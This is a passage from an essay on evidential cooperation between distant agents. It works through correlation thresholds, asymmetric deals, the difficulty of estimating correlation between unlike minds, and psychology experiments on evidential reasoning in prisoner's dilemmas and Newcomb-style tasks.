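Buhler divides Alice's uncertainty into α, her credence that the two decisions are bound to match, and Γ, her credence that Bob cooperates if there is no such link. Then *p* = α + Γ(1 − α) and *q* = Γ(1 − α), so α equals *C*. Buhler points out that a one-third credence in a perfect link is mathematically equivalent to belief in a partial link of strength 1/3. In the first game, Alice should cooperate if α exceeds 1/3, whatever Γ is. In the second, α must exceed (Γ + 1) ÷ (Γ + 3). That threshold is 1/3 if an unlinked Bob would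 certainly defect and rises to 1/2 if he would certainly cooperate.

The threshold can also move the other way. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 5, Alice would gain only 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator. The *C* she needs would then fall from 1/3 to 1/5 as an unlinked Bob became more likely to cooperate.

The calculation is usually simpler for distant agents. Oesterheld calls a player's utility additively decomposable if it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's act. He thinks this is a natural assumption for agents in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. For example, when the art lover relieves suffering, the suffering reducer gains the same amount whatever she herself does at home. Some values don't decompose this way. Someone who wants a theorem proved at least once, anywhere, gains nothing from a second proof, and someone who cares about average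 welfare can't evaluate what happens in one region without considering the others.

Treutlein suggested to Buhler that additivity explains why Γ matters in only one of the two games. Buhler then proved informally that Γ always drops out when payoffs are additive. This leaves the simple threshold, which is what Alice gives up by cooperating divided by what she gains from Bob's cooperation.

### Two strangers and a wormhole

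Christiano, in *Three reasons to cooperate*, imagines a game with higher stakes. One day our civilisation sees another through a wormhole. The two have never met and never will again. One person from each plays a single round, in which a player who cooperates takes a 1% risk of dying and a player who defects exposes the other to a 2% risk. A player's own chance of death is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
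|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1% | 3% |
| She defects | 0% | 2% |

(If the two risks are independent, the 3% is really 2.98%, because adding them double-counts the cases where both would kill her.) Defecting lowers her risk by one percentage point in both columns. Under EDT, she also has to consider how much less risk she should expect from the other player if she cooperates, which is 2% × *C*. This reduction outweighs the extra 1% risk from cooperating only if *C* exceeds 0.5.

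Each player has left her everyday life and is spending a day deciding how kindly to treat an alien. Because they have this in common, Christiano thinks *C* is probably not zero but could plausibly be extremely small, in which case correlation alone would not come close to justifying cooperation. He uses the ratio of 2 to 1 only as an example. If defecting exposed the other player to *X* times the risk that cooperating carries, the threshold would be 1/*X*. He is fairly confident that one should cooperate if *X* is large enough, unless one wants the other player to die.

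Part of that confidence comes from ordinary kindness. Let *K* be how much a player values the other's survival compared with her own, whether for its own sake or for what the survivor would go on to do. By cooperating, she spares the other a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × *K* to her. Without any correlation, she should cooperate if *K* exceeds 0.5. Christiano adds the two reasons together, so that she should cooperate if

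*K* + *C* > 0.5

If *K* is 0.2, *C* only needs to exceed 0.3. Christiano adds a third term to the sum for the other player's ability to predict her, which doesn't require the two players to be alike.

The formula slightly understates the *C* she needs. If her cooperating is evidence that the other player cooperates, it is also evidence that the other player takes the 1% risk, which matters to her if she cares about that player. Including this risk changes the condition to *K* + *C* − *KC*/2 > 0.5. With *K* at 0.2, *C* must then exceed one third instead of 0.3. The correction hardly matters when either *K* or *C* is small.

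*K* and *C* appear in the same sum, but they are different kinds of reason to cooperate. Cooperating causes the other player to be safer, so a causalist counts *K* in full. If *K* is 0.6, a player should cooperate under either theory, even with someone who decides by tossing a coin. *C* affects the decision only when kindness alone is not enough to justify cooperating.

In Oesterheld's example, *K* is zero because the suffering reducer places no value on the happy, art-making society she could set up. Suppose instead that she valued it at half a percent of what it is worth to the art lover. The 100 units she could produce for the art lover would then be worth 0.5 units to her, half of the 1 unit she gives up, so correlation would have to make up only the other half.

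### What a weak correlation demands

For a selfish player, with *K* at zero, the required benefit grows in proportion as *C* shrinks:

| *C* | Benefit needed for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than $2 |
| 0.1 | more than $10 |
| 0.01 | more than $100 |
| 0.001 | more than $1,000 |

At a *C* of 0.01, then, the art lover's cooperation must be worth more than 100 times what the suffering reducer gives up. In Oesterheld's example, she gives up 1 unit and the art lover's cooperation would be worth 100 to her, so she is exactly indifferent, even though her sacrifice in that example is already unusually small.

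Large ratios are possible outside thought experiments. In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil expect gains from diminishing returns within each region and from comparative advantage, where some agents are better placed than others to produce certain things. But a large benefit doesn't help without some correlation, which they treat as a property of particular decisions rather than of agents. Two people might agree on almost everything and still have a *C* near zero in a prisoner's dilemma because they reason about such games differently.

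A player who is unsure about EDT itself needs a still higher *C*. Buhler's main essay accordingly requires a significant credence in superrationality as well as in the link between decisions. One simple way to put a number on this is to average the evidential and causal values of cooperating, weighted by her credence in each theory. With a credence of one half in EDT, the benefit she can expect from correlation is halved while the cost stays the same, so the threshold doubles. In the $5 and $20 game, it rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (This assumes that a dollar counts equally under both theories, which someone could dispute.)

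### Players in unequal positions

Two distant agents are unlikely to face the same choice. One may be able to help the other a great deal while giving up little, and get only modest help in return. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when both still have reason to cooperate.

Alice and Bob have different options, so it is not obvious what would count as Bob doing "the same" as Alice. Finnveden therefore describes their choices more abstractly. Each can either follow a procedure that looks for a joint plan from which both expect to gain, or simply pursue their own interests. Alice's *C*, written *C*₁, is how much more likely she thinks Bob is to do his part given that she does hers. Bob's, *C*₂, is the same difference calculated from his credences about Alice.

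Let *l*₁ be what Alice gives up under the plan and *g*₁ what she receives if Bob does his part, and let *l*₂ and *g*₂ be the same amounts for Bob. Both should cooperate if:

- for Alice, *C*₁ × *g*₁ > *l*₁
- for Bob, *C*₂ × *g*₂ > *l*₂

This is the earlier threshold applied to each player separately. If each can pay $1 to give the other $3 and both correlations are 0.5, each expects to gain 50 cents.

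Now suppose that Bob can adjust his contribution, multiplying both his cost and Alice's benefit by some number *k*. Alice needs *k* to be greater than *l*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ × *g*₁), or his help won't be worth her cost. Bob needs *k* to be less than (*C*₂ × *g*₂) ÷ *l*₂, or he will be paying too much. A suitable *k* exists only if the first number is smaller than the second, which is true when

*C*₁ × *C*₂ × (*g*₂ ÷ *l*₁) × (*g*₁ ÷ *l*₂) > 1

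The last two factors are benefit-to-cost ratios. The first is how much Bob receives for each unit Alice gives up, and the second is how much Alice receives for each unit Bob gives up.

In Finnveden's main example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Neither sees the other's choice first, and both correlations are 0.5. Each dollar Alice pays gives Bob $5, and each dollar Bob pays gives Alice $1, so their ratios are 5 and 1. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is above 1, so a deal is possible. Alice needs to receive more than $2, because she should count only half of it as a return on her dollar. Bob can afford to send up to $2.50, half of the $5 he would receive. If he sends $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, both about 17 cents. Finnveden suggests that players who can't talk might settle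 on this amount because it gives them equal gains.

Slightly lower correlations would rule out any transfer. If both were 0.44 instead of 0.5, Alice would need at least $2.27, but Bob could afford no more than $2.20. If *C* were 0.01 on both sides, the product of the two ratios would have to exceed 10,000 for a transfer to work.

Finnveden points out that the product test doesn't depend on the units in which each player measures utility. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would multiply both *g*₁ and *l*₁ by ten, so the result would stay the same. We can therefore tell whether any deal exists without the comparison of utilities between agents that Oesterheld had to assume. Choosing a fair deal is harder, because "equal gains" has an obvious meaning when gains are measured in dollars, but not when one player values art and the other values relieving suffering.

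The two correlations can also differ without either player being mistaken. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives an example in which agents, before choosing, learn what one neighbour did. If Bob already has good evidence of what Alice chose, his choice gives him little further evidence about hers, so *C*₂ is close to zero. This is true even if Alice, who knows nothing about his choice, starts with a high *C*₁. Correlation then gives Bob almost no reason to pay. If Alice realises this, she should expect him to keep his money whatever she does, so she no longer has a reason to pay either.

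Finnveden also applies the test to two distant agents, Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible, and Bob, who wants as many staples as possible. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 for either. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, but Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If both correlations are 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1, or 0.06, far below 1. Equal correlations would have to exceed about 0.41 for any deal to be possible. In Finnveden's example, a trade works at 0.1 only if there are a huge number of other agents like Alice and Bob.

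With just one other agent, then, we can use arithmetic to test the objection that the correlation is too weak, and the objection often holds. The test doesn't always require a precise value of *C*. Suppose a selfish player can say only that *C* is between 0 and 0.1. If the benefit is five times the cost, cooperating requires *C* to be above 0.2, so she should defect. If the benefit is a thousand times the cost, *C* only has to be above 0.001, and her decision depends on whether she can justify an estimate higher than that.

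## Estimating the correlation without a reliable model of the other agent

In Oesterheld's example, the suffering reducer gives up 1 unit of value, and the art lover's cooperation would be worth 100 units to her. She should make the sacrifice if *C* is 0.02 but not if it is 0.002, and she has no obvious way to tell which figure is closer to the truth. She doesn't know what the art lover's brain is made of, how the art lover weighs evidence or whether the art lover has ever considered the question. She also has no record of how such agents choose and will never get one.

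The main objection is strongest here. Under EDT, a player who is convinced that the other will cooperate if and only if she does is right to cooperate. But people can be convinced without evidence, and a credence about how an unknown mind's choices vary with one's own looks like an example. Even if *C* is above zero, the sceptic can say that the suffering reducer has picked a number, that one ten times smaller would have been just as defensible, and that the decision depends entirely on which she picks, while the unit of value she would give up is certain.

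### Where a correlation could come from

Correlation is easy to estimate between near-copies, but most near-copies of the suffering reducer would want what she wants. She can infer little from her correlation with them about how the art lover will choose.

Hofstadter's argument from shared rationality requires less similarity, but we can't be sure the art lover is rational. Even if she is, she may not reach the same conclusion we do. Philosophers who have read the same books still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and Hofstadter's own friends didn't all give the same answer. If people with so much in common can reason carefully and reach opposite conclusions, then the art lover's rationality supports only a modest *C*.

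*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* suggests that players may also believe a common cause links their choices, but regions that have never exchanged a signal are unlikely to share a recent common cause.

Finally, two agents might act alike because they respond to the same reasons. This doesn't require similar brains or a shared history, so it is the most promising source of correlation with a distant stranger.

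### Acting for the same reasons

Oesterheld suspects that no simple principle determines how different agents' choices correlate, but he offers a rule that excludes many supposed correlations. If someone takes an action only because of reason X, her action is no evidence that agents who don't know or care about X will take it too.

People apply this rule without noticing. Suppose Anna wounds her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. A few days later, Bob wounds his left arm. Anyone who saw what Anna did will expect Bob to bandage his left arm with his right hand, not to bandage Anna. Anna knows she wanted to stop the bleeding, so she has even less reason to take her behaviour as a sign that people generally like to bandage things.

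The rule also blocks an obvious way to abuse the argument for cooperation. A player called Dennis might hope to make "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" the rational policy for everyone, because he wants the others' help without helping them. Another player, Dana, cares about her own payoff rather than his, so she has a similar reason to exempt herself. Dennis adopting his policy is therefore evidence that Dana will adopt "cooperate, unless your name is Dana".

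Oesterheld applies the same rule to cooperation itself. If a player cooperates for superrational reasons, meaning that she thinks her choice correlates with others' choices, this gives her no evidence about what people who reject that reasoning will do. He gives the example of a donation game against nineteen people who mock superrationality at every opportunity, where cooperating for superrational reasons would be pointless.

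This excludes many agents. A strict causalist defects whatever the suffering reducer does, and so does an agent who has never thought about correlated choices and sees no other reason to give. An agent who is simply kind may cooperate, but she would have done so anyway. If a kind donor gives because of the correlation, her choice is evidence mainly about others who also reason about correlation, rather than about other kind donors, because kindness no longer decides her choice.

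The effect on *C* is easy to underestimate. Oesterheld supposes, for the sake of argument, that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us in this respect, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01% 1% more likely to cooperate. For an agent picked at random, *C* is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. With only one such agent, the benefit would have to be more than a million times what we give up.

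Oesterheld replies to the complaint that nobody can estimate such things that people judge correlations every day, as the wounded arms show, and often after seeing a single case. People do have this skill, but Anna and Bob have the same kind of body and live among the same doctors, and observers have spent their lives correcting their expectations about people like them. The suffering reducer has had no such practice with minds that evolved elsewhere. Her everyday judgement may help her recognise which reasons would have to be shared, but she can't tell from it how many distant agents share them.

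### Putting a number on it

The simplest estimate treats the correlation as all or nothing, as Buhler's *Appendix* does. Let *s* be the suffering reducer's credence that she and the art lover run the same decision procedure on this question, and so must choose alike. If the art lover's choice is otherwise independent of hers, *C* equals *s*. This is only an illustration, but it replaces a vague question about correlation with a more definite one about how likely the two are to share a decision procedure.

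Jim Buhler, in an essay written in June 2023, argues that this is much less likely than writers on evidential cooperation tend to assume. On his account, two agents' decisions are linked only if they meet three conditions:

1. They follow compatible decision theories. For example, both allow correlation to count as a reason.
2. They process information in similar enough ways that the same evidence would lead them to the same beliefs about whether their decisions are linked.
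3. They have received compatible evidence, so that they do in fact arrive at those beliefs.

Oesterheld had argued mainly from the first. He doubts that people correlate only with their near-copies, because a very large range of minds can follow the same decision theory. Two agents can both follow EDT while having quite different values and ways of assigning conditional probabilities. The art lover's love of art doesn't prevent her from being an evidentialist.

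Buhler accepts this but denies that it is enough. In his earlier essay on the prisoner's dilemma, he imagined two evidentialists, John and Arif. John thinks compatible decision theories are enough to link their choices. Arif thinks a link requires something more, which he and John don't have. Both apply EDT correctly, but they have different reasons to cooperate because they disagree about whether their choices are linked, which is what matters under EDT.

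One can combine the conditions by multiplying credences. Suppose the suffering reducer thinks there is a 20% chance that the art lover has a compatible decision theory, a 10% chance that, if so, the art lover also processes evidence similarly, and a 10% chance that, if both hold, the art lover's evidence is compatible. Then *s* is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002. None of these guesses is absurdly low, but *C* is then only a fifth of the 0.01 the suffering reducer needs. If she doubled each guess, *C* would be 0.016 and she should make the sacrifice.

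It's debatable whether the second and third conditions belong on the list. Suppose two agents reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share a decision procedure, by completely different routes. If they then apply the same procedure to those beliefs, they will choose alike, and it doesn't seem to matter how they came by them. Buhler answers with the case of a program that always cooperates. Alice might cooperate because she believes her decision is linked to the program's. But the program would have cooperated even if she had defected, so she has given up a payoff because of a false belief.

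The two positions are closer than they look. Under EDT, Alice's choice depends on her credences, so she should cooperate if she is confident that her choice is correlated with the other agent's, even if she is wrong. But she has to ask whether that confidence is reasonable, and the main thing that could justify it is that both agents process similar evidence in similar ways. Buhler's conditions are more convincing as a list of things for her to investigate than as strict requirements.

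### Alice before and after lunch

Buhler argues that *s* is low because human decisions change easily. Alice, his example of someone considering this kind of cooperation, may respond to the same fact quite differently depending on her mood and on the status, appearance or voice of the person who tells her. Even her own decisions on different days might therefore fail to correlate with each other.

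He describes his own reasoning as an example. On an ambitious day, he would start by assuming that his decision had no link to the other player's, look for reasons to think otherwise, adjust his credence and then calculate what to do. Conversations with a colleague strongly influenced which reasons he would check, and his mood might affect how far he adjusted his credence. On a less ambitious day, he would decide that looking for such reasons was not worth his time, and would defect.

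Buhler then asks who is more likely to make the same decision as Alice does after lunch. One candidate is Alice before lunch. The other is a randomly chosen agent from somewhere in the universe, who also believes in this kind of cooperation but has no common origin with her. He expects readers to bet confidently on Alice before lunch. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the explanation is usually common descent and only occasionally convergent evolution. He thinks the same is true of linked decisions. (He infers that agents whose choices correlate will tend to share values too, as DiGiovanni also expects.)

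Buhler is surely right about the bet, but it only shows which correlation is stronger. *C* might be 0.6 for Alice before lunch and 0.02 for the stranger, and 0.02 would be enough for the suffering reducer. To show that the stranger's *C* is negligible, he must also claim that small differences destroy the correlation, and moods alone would hardly do that. Suppose two agents would reach the same verdict if nothing distracted them, the decider thinks either verdict equally likely, and each agent's mood independently has a probability *e* of reversing her choice. Then *C* is (1 − 2*e*)².

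| Chance that mood reverses each choice | *C* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.01 |

Moods would have to make each choice nearly random before *C* fell to 0.01. If links between choices come in degrees, a disturbance only weakens them. Buhler treats a link as either present or absent, for simplicity, which makes it natural to think that any disturbance breaks it. But the calculation of *C* assumes that the two agents would reach the same verdict when undisturbed, which is plausible for Alice before and after lunch but is what we are trying to find out about an agent who evolved elsewhere.

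Buhler warned that he had stated the essay's views more strongly than he held them, and he hesitated to publish it because he had come to disagree with parts of it. Still, people much more favourable to cooperation accept some of its points. Christiano, who granted that *C* could be extremely small in his wormhole game, also calls it really hard to estimate. His two players at least face the same game on the same day, unlike the suffering reducer and the art lover, who face different choices in different worlds.

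### Whether an abstract choice is easier to share

Describing the two situations abstractly, as Finnveden did for players in unequal positions, can make them more alike. The suffering reducer and the art lover have different options, but each is deciding whether to pursue her own values or to help others at a favourable rate. They face the same choice if both think of it in those terms.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece to Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil's essay, extends this idea by suggesting that an agent might commit once to doing her best from then on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. The piece expresses optimism that this commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of, that they are able to make it, and that they are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to. If so, differences between their later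 opportunities don't matter.

Each of these assumptions is open to doubt, but the second is the most troublesome. A person can intend to help others without binding her future self to do it. Suppose the suffering reducer makes the commitment on Monday and finds on Friday that honouring it would mean giving up 1 unit. She must now decide again, knowing what she decided on Monday. What she does on Friday may be evidence about others who have made such a commitment and are in a similar position, but it needn't be much evidence about everyone who was considering one.

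She could try to bind herself, for example by spending her time among people with different values until her own values change. But this is risky, because she might later discover a mistake in the argument. It's also a much more specific decision than "adopt this policy", so fewer distant agents face one like it.

Oesterheld's rule about reasons limits how useful an abstract description can be. Dennis could describe his policy as "do whatever benefits me", but if Dana adopted the same policy, she would benefit herself. A description captures a real similarity only if it picks out the considerations that lead each agent to act. "Help others at a favourable rate" captures a real similarity between agents who cooperate because the exchange is favourable, but it doesn't extend to an agent who helps others for an unrelated reason, even though the same words describe what she does.

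The abstractness of the argument for cooperating gives some support to a positive *C*. Two agents with different senses, histories and planets may still both notice that each could gain if agents like them all helped one another. But this leaves open how many such agents would act on it.

### Estimates that nothing can correct

So far, the suffering reducer's difficulty has been a lack of information. A more radical worry is that even very capable reasoners with plenty of information might never agree about *C*, because no fact would show which of them was right.

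Suppose two programs, Ada and Ben, are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code but can't run it. Ada notices that the two programs have a similar structure and concludes that Ben will probably cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. If she then cooperates, Ben's move is evidence about the first prediction, but the second is never tested. If the programs are deterministic, it was mathematically impossible for her to defect, and asking what Ben would have done if she had is a little like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second decimal digit of π were 9.

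Successful reasoners get good at predicting things they can check, such as whether a theorem is true or what a program actually outputs. They develop rules of thumb for this and then apply them to questions about choices that nobody will make. Two sets of rules might do equally well on everything that can be checked and still give different answers about those choices. Competition among reasoners would therefore eliminate bad mathematics but might do little to make their estimates of *C* agree.

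This could prevent cooperation between agents who would both welcome it. Suppose Ada considers adopting a rule that would make her easier to cooperate with. Going by her rules of thumb, she expects Ben to respond badly, so she doesn't adopt it. Ben would in fact have decided to reciprocate, but he sees that she hasn't adopted the rule, and they both defect. Neither discovers a mistake, because both were making predictions about a case that never arose, so they could keep missing the same opportunity indefinitely. Talking might not help. If Ada promises to cooperate if Ben says a certain word, he still has to judge how she would act if he said it, and that is the kind of question they disagree about.

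If Ada sometimes cooperated at random, she might discover that Ben reciprocates. But random choices are sometimes bad, and they could also disrupt cooperation that was already working. The suffering reducer can't experiment this way because she will never learn what the art lover did. She therefore can't test her prediction, even for the choice she actually makes.

Oesterheld is more hopeful. He compares finding the correlations between decisions to finding the principle behind an act in Kant's ethics, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Nobody knows exactly how to identify that principle, and there may be no single correct way. But Oesterheld thinks correlations probably do have correct values, which would follow from a solution to decision theory and a full account of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. He concedes that the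 solution probably depends on prior beliefs. This is a large concession, because two agents with different priors could then both follow the correct method and still disagree.

How much agents would disagree about *C* depends on how similar good reasoners are. If most successful prediction relies on a few efficient methods, capable agents everywhere might find those methods and make similar estimates. Almost any successful reasoner would learn that exact copies act alike. It's less clear that they would agree on how strongly the choices of an agent who wants to reduce suffering correlate with those of an agent who loves art.

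When nobody can test two estimates directly, it is also possible to test the methods that produced them. Suppose two people are advising the suffering reducer. One thinks the art lover is 90% likely to cooperate if the suffering reducer does and 30% likely if she doesn't, while the other thinks the two probabilities are nearly equal. It would be better to try both advisers' methods on many other questions whose answers can be checked, and then trust the method with the better record, than to average the two estimates. Averaging would give a careless method as much weight as a careful one.

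The advisers could go further and pool their methods from the beginning. They would use each rule of thumb to predict everything that either of them had observed, and give more weight to the rules that predicted well. This is more thorough, because a rule that looks good beside one adviser's weak alternatives may look poor beside the other's, but it takes much more work.

Both approaches assume that a method that works on checkable questions will also work on the art lover. All generalising from experience relies on assumptions like this, not just reasoning about distant agents, but the assumption is weaker when the new case is less like the tested ones. If a method has predicted well which programs or people will choose alike, that is some reason to trust it about strangers, but less reason to trust it about minds that share no history with anyone it was tested on.

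### A small correlation and an unknown one

People who reject the sacrifice sometimes say that *C* is tiny and sometimes that nobody knows its value, and these objections have different consequences.

Someone who says that *C* is small has an estimate she can compare with the threshold, so a large enough benefit should change her mind. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that a "small influence" could mean either a slight but definite effect on the other agent's choice or a small chance of changing it completely. With a single other agent, this distinction makes no difference to *C*.

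For a Bayesian, who assigns a precise probability to everything, an unknown *C* isn't a separate problem. She considers the values it might have and averages them, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. (This assumes that her own choice doesn't change those weights.) The suffering reducer might think as follows:

| Strength of the link | Her credence | Contribution to *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0 |
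| 0.02 | 9% | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 |

Her *C* is 0.0118, so she should make the sacrifice, even though she thinks there is probably no link. Most of *C* comes from the 2% chance of a strong link. If she halves that credence and gives the other 1% to there being no link, *C* falls to 0.0068 and she should refuse. A Bayesian can't avoid guessing, because ignoring the correlation amounts to guessing that *C* is zero.

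Oesterheld's argument that *C* is at least positive suggests another way for her to estimate it. Suppose she thinks that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered this kind of cooperation decide to cooperate. She then learns that one of them, chosen at random, does. It would be strange to lower her estimate, and she should raise it a little, by an amount that depends on how confident she was. If she treats her own decision as one more such case, it is also evidence about the others.

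In a standard model of learning from samples, if her initial estimate is as firm as one based on *n* observed choices, then *C* is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). *C* is therefore 0.01 when *n* is 99 and 0.001 when *n* is 999. So the less she knows about how often such agents cooperate, the higher her *C* should be, and the stronger her case for sacrifice.

This seems too easy, because it assumes that her decision is a fair sample of decisions like the art lover's. Buhler would deny that, since he thinks her choice depends largely on peculiarities of her own mind. He recommends that people start from the "no-big-deal prior", which means doing what they would have done without considering this kind of cooperation, and depart from it only if they find solid evidence. A Bayesian can begin with very low credence in any link, but would need some reason to start at 0.0001 rather than 0.01. Buhler's appeal to fragility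 supports a low number but isn't enough to choose between them.

Someone might conclude that no precise estimate of the correlation is justified. DiGiovanni criticises what he sees as uncritical acceptance of precise Bayesianism, which has well-developed alternatives. One is to represent an agent's beliefs by a set of credences instead of a single one. The *maximality rule* then permits an option unless some other option is better according to every credence in the set.

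Suppose the suffering reducer can say only that *C* lies somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.1. The value of giving up 1 unit depends on how much the art lover's cooperation would be worth to her:

| Benefit | Net value at lowest *C* | Net value at highest *C* | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.9995 | −0.5 | Only refusing |
| 100 | −0.99 | +9 | Either |
| 20,000 | +1 | +1,999 | Only sacrificing |

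In Oesterheld's example, with a benefit of 100, she may either keep the payoff or give it up. If her set includes a *C* of exactly zero, no benefit from this one agent, however large, can require her to give it up. An opponent who says that *C* is unknown can therefore defend keeping the payoff. But under this rule she can't say that giving it up is a mistake, unless the benefit is too small to justify it even at the highest *C*. To reach that stronger conclusion, she needs a more cautious rule, such as judging each option by the least favourable credence in the set.

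DiGiovanni quotes one critic of the maximality rule, who complains that under it "basically everything becomes permissible, which seems highly undesirable." He answers that this follows only if people judge acts solely by their total consequences, and that someone can still refuse to do obviously evil things on other grounds. That answer doesn't help the suffering reducer much, since both of her options are decent. DiGiovanni also doesn't think anyone can settle which approach to uncertainty is right by asking which performs best, because what counts as performing well is part of the dispute.

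*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues against treating keeping the payoff as the safe option when the correlation is unknown. If choices are evidence about distant agents, every choice is, whether or not the person making it has those agents in mind. A suffering reducer who carries on with her own work also gets evidence about what others do, and she is just as unsure what that evidence is worth. She could act as if no such correlations existed, because only then would she know what to do. The paper expresses discomfort with this move, since always assuming away whatever one is clueless about would mean making many other bets that are just as uncomfortable.

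## Checking the estimate against experiments

Experiments can show how often people on Earth treat their own choice as evidence about someone else's, though they can't include the art lover. According to Oesterheld's rule about reasons, the rarer this reasoning is, the lower the suffering reducer's *C* should be.

### Hofstadter's friends and their reasons

Of the twenty friends who played Hofstadter's game in 1983, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector made $43 and each cooperator $15.

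Oesterheld reprints some of their explanations, and none of the cooperators he quotes gave Hofstadter's reason. Dan Dennett compared the choice to the sale of the Brooklyn Bridge and preferred being the buyer to being the seller. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the argument from similarity. He assumed that the others thought as he did, and since he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, he inferred that six or seven players would cooperate. This was an excellent estimate. But he did not treat his decision as further evidence about the others. He took the number as fixed and calculated that he would earn more by defecting.

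Hofstadter's twenty acquaintances are a poor sample of people in general. Still, he had picked people he expected to see the point, and he reports that many of them considered the idea that everyone would think alike but didn't take it seriously enough.

### Choosing an act for what it indicates

People sometimes choose an act for the good news it brings. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, asked students to hold an arm in very cold water, exercise, and then put the arm in the water again. They told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. The students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to change it.

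In a second experiment, students imagined supporting a party in an election. Some read that turnout among the two parties' supporters would decide the result, and others read that unaligned voters would decide it. Students in the first group were more willing to vote. One vote has the same effect in both cases, but a supporter's decision to vote is better evidence about what other supporters will do than about what unaligned voters will do.

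The reasoning in the voting experiment is close to what evidential cooperation needs. The cold-water experiment is more like the chewing-gum case, in which most evidentialists agree that one shouldn't act for the sake of good news. So the same habit of mind may lead people both to cooperate with strangers who resemble them and to deceive themselves about the health of their hearts.

Eldar Shafir and Tversky (1992) looked for evidential reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Sometimes they told players what the other player had chosen, and sometimes they didn't. Oesterheld quotes a later summary of the results:

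| What the player knew | Share who defected |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 97% |
| The other had cooperated | 84% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 63% |

When players didn't know the other's move, 37% cooperated, compared with 3% when they knew the other had defected and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. This is odd if people reason only about causes, because the rate under uncertainty should then fall between 3% and 16%. Evidential reasoning would explain it, since a player's own choice is little evidence about the other's move once she knows that move. Oesterheld adds that altruism and concern for reputation can't explain the pattern, because both would encourage people to cooperate with someone they knew had cooperated. He notes that the standard explanation is that people are irrational.

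The pattern doesn't always appear. *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) cites a 2007 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which the same people played both simultaneously and in turn. With all three sets of payoffs, people were more likely to cooperate when they knew the other player had cooperated than when both moved simultaneously. We would expect this if people like to return favours. Some may also have reasoned evidentially, but Shafir and Tversky's figures are a weak basis for estimating how many people do.

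### Perceived similarity

Ilan Fischer of the University of Haifa proposes that people cooperate when they think the other player is similar enough to them. He measures similarity as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and calculates from the payoffs how high it must be for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. This is the same quantity as Lewis's reliability, so *C* is again twice this probability minus 1. In *Friend or Foe* (2009), Fischer found that people who cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tended to report a higher probability that the other player would choose as they did.

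An experiment with 215 undergraduates varied both the payoffs and how similar the other player seemed. The share who cooperated was:

| Similarity needed | Seemed less similar | Seemed more similar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 (*C* of 0.26) | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 (*C* of 0.60) | 25% | 34% |

Both differences are in the direction Fischer predicted. But people may also be kinder to those who resemble them, in which case the experiment raised *K* in Christiano's sum as well as *C*. The reported probabilities are ambiguous too. Someone who has already decided to cooperate may reasonably conclude that others like her will do the same, but then her estimate follows from her choice and can't have been the reason for it.

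According to Schneider and Shields, Charness and colleagues found that cooperation rose from about 23% to 60% when the payoff from mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6 and the other payoffs stayed the same. This increase has several possible explanations. A higher payoff from mutual cooperation lowers the correlation an evidentialist needs to justify cooperating, but it also appeals to people who want a large total, equal shares or a good result for whoever is worst off.

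Schneider and Shields separated those last three motives by making the payoffs unequal. Players who would get $4 from mutual cooperation cooperated more often when their partner would also get $4 than when the partner would get $6. A selfish evidentialist would care about her partner's payoff only as a clue to what the partner would do. A dislike of unequal shares explains the result more directly, without any belief about correlation.

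### A sure dollar and an AI predictor

A version of Newcomb's problem removes these social motives, because nobody else gains or loses. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested 1,305 people in four studies. In the main task, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only B. The experimenters told them that an AI had already predicted their choice and that B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take B alone. The experimenters didn't say how accurate the AI was. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what was in B.

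The first two studies used real money. The third used hypothetical choices, such as whether to attend a job interview when another company may already have rejected candidates it expected to look elsewhere. The table gives the share who took only box B, or made the equivalent choice:

| Study | With an AI prediction | Without a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Second (601 people) | 42% after chatting with the AI, 45% otherwise | 15.3% |
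| Third (303 people) | 26.7% | 10.6% |

In the third study, the share rose to 36.6% when the predictor was a human expert.

Naito and Shirado attribute these choices to two conditions. People must believe the AI can predict them, and they must have what the paper calls internal coherence, meaning that they expect to act as they anticipate acting. Someone who meets both conditions will associate taking one box with $3 and taking both boxes with $1.

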